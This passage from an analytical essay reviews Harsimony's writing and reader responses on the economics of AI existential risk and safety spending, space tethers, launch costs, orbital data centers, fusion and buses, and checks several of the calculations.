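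The commenter noticed that the essay had drawn little response on LessWrong and suggested posting it on the EA Forum. Seven weeks later a different post about Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma'* (TomHoulden, 2024), appeared there and reached 68 karma, though its only comment was an automatic summary. It explained the paper for non-economists and then changed the assumption that society gets AI now or never, which Harsimony had kept.

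In Jones's simpler model, the economy stops growing once society shuts the AI down. TomHoulden let the economy keep growing at 2% a year, which gives people less reason to accept the AI's risk. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. He then looked at a six-month pause that would cut the AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare by 3.27% in the best case but lowered it in most other cases, because it delayed the benefits of growth.

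TomHoulden also let society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% for each year of waiting. His original results favored a pause only when extra consumption kept much of its value. In August 2025 he added a correction saying that his code had stopped at a local optimum, a choice better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. With new code, pausing was worthwhile in more cases, so the original results are a poor argument against it. The model assumes that waiting alone reduces risk, but TomHoulden noted that a pause would need to come with investment in safety.

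### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones later examined that investment in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the money reduces the risk effectively enough. In most of the cases he modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations were given no weight.

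This argument is sturdier than the one about acceptable risk because it doesn't need a forecast of population growth centuries from now, though it still needs an estimate of what safety spending can achieve. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (the date must be wrong, since the slides discuss the 2025 paper), put the baseline result at about 16% of income. Lashkari questioned whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. He also asked whether human extinction is really no worse than the deaths of all the individuals involved. Jones had raised the same doubt in 2023, when he noted that a 10% chance of extinction counts the same in his model as the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk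 than his model implies.

Harsimony called it "a big if" to assume that society could make a collective decision about AI, and the spending model has the same difficulty. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest heavily but observes that Jones never specifies who would pay. National governments could each pay in proportion to the size of their economies, but each has a reason not to, because it would still benefit from the others' work.

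## Which future technologies will be cheap enough to matter

Jones's model reduces everything AI might invent to a growth rate. In other essays, Harsimony tried to estimate what particular inventions would cost. Splitting Infinity's *The economics of space tethers* does this for long rotating cables in orbit that catch spacecraft and throw them to higher speeds.

### Throwing spacecraft with a cable

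Suppose the middle of a tether circles Earth at 7.5 km/s while its ends spin around the middle at 2 km/s. At the bottom of its swing, an end moves backward relative to the middle, so it travels at 5.5 km/s and a rocket at that speed can hook on. Half a turn later, the end is moving forward and releases the rocket at 9.5 km/s. The rocket gains 4 km/s, twice the tip speed, without burning any fuel.

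A free boost is valuable because fuel needs rise exponentially with speed. To gain a speed of Δv, a rocket that weighs m when empty of fuel must burn

F = m(e^(Δv/u) − 1)

Here u is the exhaust speed, about 3.7 km/s for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Harsimony's main example is a trip to the Moon from low orbit, which takes 5.66 km/s. With m at 200 tonnes, the rocket burns 713 tonnes of fuel.

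Somebody also has to launch the tether, which must be heavy enough not to snap. Harsimony gives its mass as

M = m × √π × s × (V/C) × e^((V/C)²)

V is the tip speed and s is a safety factor, which Harsimony sets at 2. C measures how strong the material is for its weight, and is about 2 km/s for glass fiber. A faster tether saves more fuel on each trip, but its mass grows rapidly with speed. If it wears out after 100 throws, the best tip speed is 1.74 km/s and the tether weighs 1,310 tonnes. The rocket then burns 159 tonnes of fuel per trip. The fuel used to build the tether, spread over the 100 throws, adds 134 tonnes per trip, for a total of 293 tonnes.

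This is probably too favorable. The 200 tonnes include the rocket itself, and only its cargo can become part of a tether. If half the weight is cargo, construction takes twice as much fuel, and the best possible total is about 400 tonnes. In another example, the essay calculates that a tether cuts Starship's fuel needs 8.83-fold, but it seems to compare the booster's fuel with the upper stage's needs. For the upper stage alone, the same formula gives a 3.9-fold saving.

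Harsimony concluded that durability matters more than exotic materials. Under the essay's formulas, a glass tether that lasted 1,000 throws would cut the total for the Moon trip to about 75 tonnes, though the tether itself would weigh around 6,000 tonnes. Operators can also make up for weaker materials by using several tethers in a row.

### What readers said about tethers

The first commenter on LessWrong asked what happens to the tether, since it must lose whatever momentum the rocket gains. Throwing 200 tonnes to the Moon slows a 1,310-tonne tether by about 0.5 km/s, which would drop a tether in a low circular orbit into the atmosphere. Harsimony's appendix says that a tether must be 10 to 100 times as heavy as its load to store momentum, but the one in the Moon example is only 6.6 times as heavy. A heavier tether or a higher orbit would help, but either would take more fuel to set up.

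Readers suggested ways to restore a tether's momentum. One calculated that catching a 1,000-ton object every two weeks would take 10,000 of the ion thrusters used on Starlink satellites, plus 14 hectares of solar panels. Harsimony thought thrusters would be too slow and preferred to catch mass falling from higher orbits, such as oxygen mined on the Moon, which could also refuel rockets. Harsimony conceded that this was another reason tethers need a mature space industry first.

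A more technical critic warned that a rocket hooking on would send a wave of tension along the cable and set it vibrating. Harsimony admitted having "glossed over this" but guessed that the vibrations wouldn't increase the force along the cable. That guess is doubtful, because a load applied suddenly to an elastic cable can briefly cause up to twice the tension of the same load applied gently, enough to use up the whole safety factor. Harsimony was also counting on that factor to cover fibers broken by micrometeorites.

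The same critic pointed out that docking in space is usually slow and gentle, while here the rocket would have only one brief chance to be caught. Harsimony called the catch a key engineering challenge that "I probably can't solve from my armchair", but thought a miss would waste only fuel if the rocket could land again. Another commenter suggested throwing only cheap tanks of fuel at first. A reader of Splitting Infinity preferred non-rotating tethers, which give a smaller boost but are much easier to meet.

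The critic also doubted there would be much demand for tethers, because most customers just want satellites in orbit. Harsimony agreed that a tether can't help a satellite reach low orbit, and that the main benefit is for trips to the Moon and beyond. So tethers will matter only if launches from Earth become cheap enough for people to do much in space.

### How cheap launches can get

Harsimony estimated the limit in *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* (2026) using the idiot index, which is the price of a finished good divided by the cost of its raw materials. The index is about 5 for metals. Harsimony treated fuel as the raw material of a flight, put the index at 4 to 6 for airlines, and thought 10 would be generous for rockets.

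A Starship launch uses about 1,030 tonnes of methane at $0.158 per kilogram and 3,870 tonnes of liquid oxygen at $0.10 per kilogram. This fuel costs $550,000, or $5.50 per kilogram of a 100-tonne cargo. Harsimony multiplied this by 10 to estimate a launch price of $55 per kilogram, then raised the estimate to about $100 because SpaceX pays two to four times these prices for fuel. Harsimony thought $100 was probably the lowest price to hope for.

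The weak point is the multiplier. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) avoids it by spreading the $90 million cost of building a Starship over its flights and adding the cost of operating each one. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes a cargo of 150 tonnes and $0.9 million of propellant per launch. The last column shows the idiot index, which is Forethought's cost per flight divided by the propellant cost.

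| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram | Idiot index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 million | $93 | 16 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | 8 |
| 50 | $4.8 million | $32 | 5 |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | 3 |

Harsimony's $100 per kilogram is therefore roughly what Starship launches would cost if each vehicle flew ten times. The cost could physically go lower, since propellant and ground operations come to only about $13 per kilogram. But an index of 3 would mean rockets were simpler to run than airliners, which is hard to believe.

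Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026, and SpaceX had not yet reused Starship's upper stage, which has to survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C. Forethought estimated that Starship could reach the necessary price and launch rate in three to five years if development stayed on track. A reader of Forethought's newsletter called this far too optimistic and gave less than a 5% chance of launches at $100 per kilogram, or of daily launches, by 2032.

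### Data centers in orbit

Launch prices matter most for running AI on computers in orbit, a plan that several companies now take seriously. In its stock market filing of May 2026, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go*, SpaceX gives a long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing every year. Harsimony accepted that data centers in space would work and could make a profit, but argued that they would always lose to data centers on the ground because each component costs more in space for the same performance.

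Harsimony proposed building two identical radiators, sending one to orbit and leaving the other on the ground, to see which gets rid of more heat. If the one on the ground does better, cooling must be cheaper on Earth, because a data center there could use the same radiator without paying to launch it.

At 75°C, a square meter of radiator in orbit gives off about 750 watts. The same radiator on the ground radiates just as much but absorbs about 375 watts from surroundings at 20°C. Air carries away another 10 watts for each degree that the radiator is warmer than the air, or 550 watts in all. The radiator therefore sheds a net total of about 925 watts on Earth, more than it does in orbit.

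Earth's advantage is narrow, though. The 10-watt figure is for air with some wind, and Harsimony noted that it is nearer 6 in still air, which would lower Earth's total to about 705 watts. Forethought expects radiators in orbit to run at 20 to 40°C, and at 40°C the radiator in orbit gives off more heat than the one on the ground, 490 watts against 315. Adding a fan puts Earth ahead again, raising its total to about 2,100 watts at 40°C and 5,900 at 75°C. But a fan can't cool a 40°C radiator on a 40°C day, which is one reason data centers also buy chillers.

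Cooling is too small an expense to decide whether data centers should be put in orbit. Forethought puts radiators at 2% to 5% of the total cost, which is less than cooling costs for data centers on Earth. Harsimony puts energy at 7% of a data center's costs, so even free power in orbit would save little.

Energy is also an exception to the claim that everything costs more in space. Harsimony estimated that solar power costs about $50 per megawatt-hour in orbit and $39 to $52 on Earth, which is roughly the same. Harsimony expected it to become cheaper on Earth than in orbit as its cost on Earth fell toward $20. A reader objected that electricity costs more in Germany, which has a lot of solar power, than in France. Harsimony replied that a cost of $20 in sunny places would still mean about $60 in cloudy ones, which is cheaper than most wholesale power today.

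These estimates depend heavily on how reliable the power supply has to be. Harsimony allowed 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt of steady supply, enough to keep the power on 97% of the time. Forethought's all-renewable design allows 80 kilowatt-hours to keep the power on more than 99.9% of the time, and batteries make up 69% of its cost. Using gas turbines as backup makes the ground-based system much cheaper.

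Forethought estimated the total cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. On Earth, it would cost $37.6 billion with grid power and $36.8 billion with solar panels and gas. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The chips account for $25.6 billion in every case. At $100 per kilogram, the price Harsimony considered the floor, orbit would be about 5% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth.

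That lead is too small to rely on. The $35 billion figure assumes servers 17% lighter than those on Earth, and a commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Will we really put data centers in space?* thought the $4 billion allowed for satellite hardware was too low for everything it has to cover. An overrun of less than 50% on that hardware would erase the lead. The rate at which chips would fail in orbit is another large uncertainty, as Forethought admits. Its totals assume that about 9% fail each year and can't be replaced, so 38% would have failed after five years. According to *SpaceX IPO, Orbital Data Centers, and Three Card Monte*, SpaceX concedes in its own filing that it has never operated AI computers in orbit and has no ready way to repair them.

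Forethought also compares future satellites with present-day data centers on Earth, which Harsimony considered unfair. Harsimony seems right, because data centers on the ground will also have improved by the time launches cost $100. The case that orbit will be much cheaper therefore depends on launch costs falling well below Harsimony's floor.

### Permits and power on Earth

Limits on building power plants, rather than cost, may decide whether AI data centers go to space. One LessWrong commenter recalled Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, arguing on a podcast that Western countries wouldn't let anyone build enough power plants for AI on the ground. Harsimony's essay had dismissed the idea that permits are easier to get for space, since rockets need permits too. In the comments, Harsimony saw the argument for a near-term limit on power but expected the incentives to build data centers to overcome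 it. Another commenter noted that data center operators could outbid other users for existing electricity, because it is such a small part of their costs.

The evidence on how hard it is to build data centers on Earth is mixed. Forethought reports that a grid connection can take up to five years in many parts of the United States, and cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. But Musk's company xAI opened a data center in Memphis in 122 days, with gas turbines on site. Forethought doesn't think any of these obstacles is decisive yet.

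Rockets currently face a stricter limit. American regulators allow Starship 145 launches a year from its approved sites, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take some 29,000 launches, or nearly 80 a day. Forethought expects the government to raise the cap because current policy favors the space industry. The EA Forum commenter replied that builders on Earth can choose among many jurisdictions, while a launch company has in effect only one. That seems a strong point against going to space to escape regulation.

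### Whether the method can predict anything

Harsimony also applied the idiot index to fusion power, with much less success. The essay's estimate is $36 per megawatt-hour for a reactor that runs on deuterium, a form of hydrogen, at $4,000 per kilogram, assuming an index of 100. Only 36 cents of that is fuel, and the rest comes from the multiplier.

A commenter asked whether the estimate would halve if the price of deuterium halved. It would, which makes no sense because the price of deuterium is almost useless for predicting the price of a reactor. Harsimony conceded that an index of 100 was "too far of an extrapolation" and suggested looking at the costs of magnets and radiation shielding instead. The objection also applies to rockets, but less strongly, because their index is smaller and Forethought's separate method gives similar prices.

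*A response to splitting infinity* (donald532703) agrees with Harsimony about launch prices and orbital data centers but disputes the premise that rough estimates are always too optimistic. It argues that if the world made ten times as much hydrogen by electrolysis, somebody would probably find a cheaper way to do it. Harsimony allows for such price declines in solar power but not in its rivals. The response also defends nanotechnology. Harsimony had argued that an ordinary factory will always beat tiny robots that gather metal and assemble a car. The response counters that potatoes are cheap although they grow by something very like self-replicating nanotechnology. This example shows that such machines can be cheap once they exist, but not that anyone can design one that makes cars.

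Another commenter expected nearly all of Harsimony's predictions to come true, but thought the few failures would include whatever mattered most. By this commenter's estimate, solar panels might have passed Harsimony's test in about 2015, and lithium-ion batteries in 2020, after five decades of work and $1 trillion to $2 trillion of spending. People made those investments only because they used a less demanding test. Harsimony agreed, and said the fusion estimate was uncertain enough that fusion could beat solar with some luck. The essay encourages people to keep working on everything it criticizes. Its method is better suited to deciding what to build now than what to research.

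A third objection was that AI might automate all of space industry. Robots don't need air or food, and the commenter thought huge structures in space could multiply the available computing power by ten billion or more. Harsimony had partly anticipated this in the essay, arguing that robot labor won't be free because every robot has other uses. Automation would also make building on Earth cheaper, so it would favor space only once Earth runs short of room or cooling. Harsimony thought that was a long way off, since the atmosphere sheds about ten million times as much heat as all AI produces. Nearly all of that heat comes from the sun, so the spare capacity is far smaller, but even 1% of the total would allow AI to grow 100,000-fold.

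Harsimony also rejects passenger trains in the essay, quoting the economist Ed Glaeser's "Bus good, train bad", and guessed in the comments that one lane of closely spaced buses could carry about as many people as a rail line. A reader did the calculation for New York. A ten-car subway train holds at least 2,000 people and can run every two minutes, so the line can carry at least 60,000 people an hour. A long bus holds 150, so matching that would take 400 buses an hour, or one every 9 seconds. The buses would need huge stations and 13 or 14 times as many drivers as the subway. The reader added that driverless buses linked in groups of ten would solve both problems, but would effectively be a subway.

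Harsimony thanked the reader and asked whether two bus lanes might fit in the space of one subway line, but thought the widths looked similar. The calculation is convincing for the busiest routes in big cities, and the reader agreed that buses are enough in many other places. A commenter who works in a field close to gene therapy complained that the essay listed the drawbacks of gene therapy without showing that its trials fail more often or cost more than others. Harsimony was just as gracious to this commenter.

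### What Harsimony is optimistic about

One reader enjoyed the essay but came away with a "disappointingly mundane vision of the future", and asked what Harsimony did expect to work. Harsimony was "pretty optimistic about the future in general" and gave a long list that included AI safely automating all tasks, flying cars, self-driving cars, an economy run mostly on sun, wind and batteries, and space tethers. In the longer term, Harsimony thought it feasible to copy human brains into computers and surround the sun with solar collectors.

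Harsimony also hoped that AI would create enough wealth for people to pursue wild ideas without needing to make a profit. A country might found a colony on Mars out of national pride, or a few civilians might leave the solar system on a lightsail just because they can. In that future, a technology could matter without being cheaper than the alternatives, and most of the essay's cost comparisons would no longer be reasons against building it.
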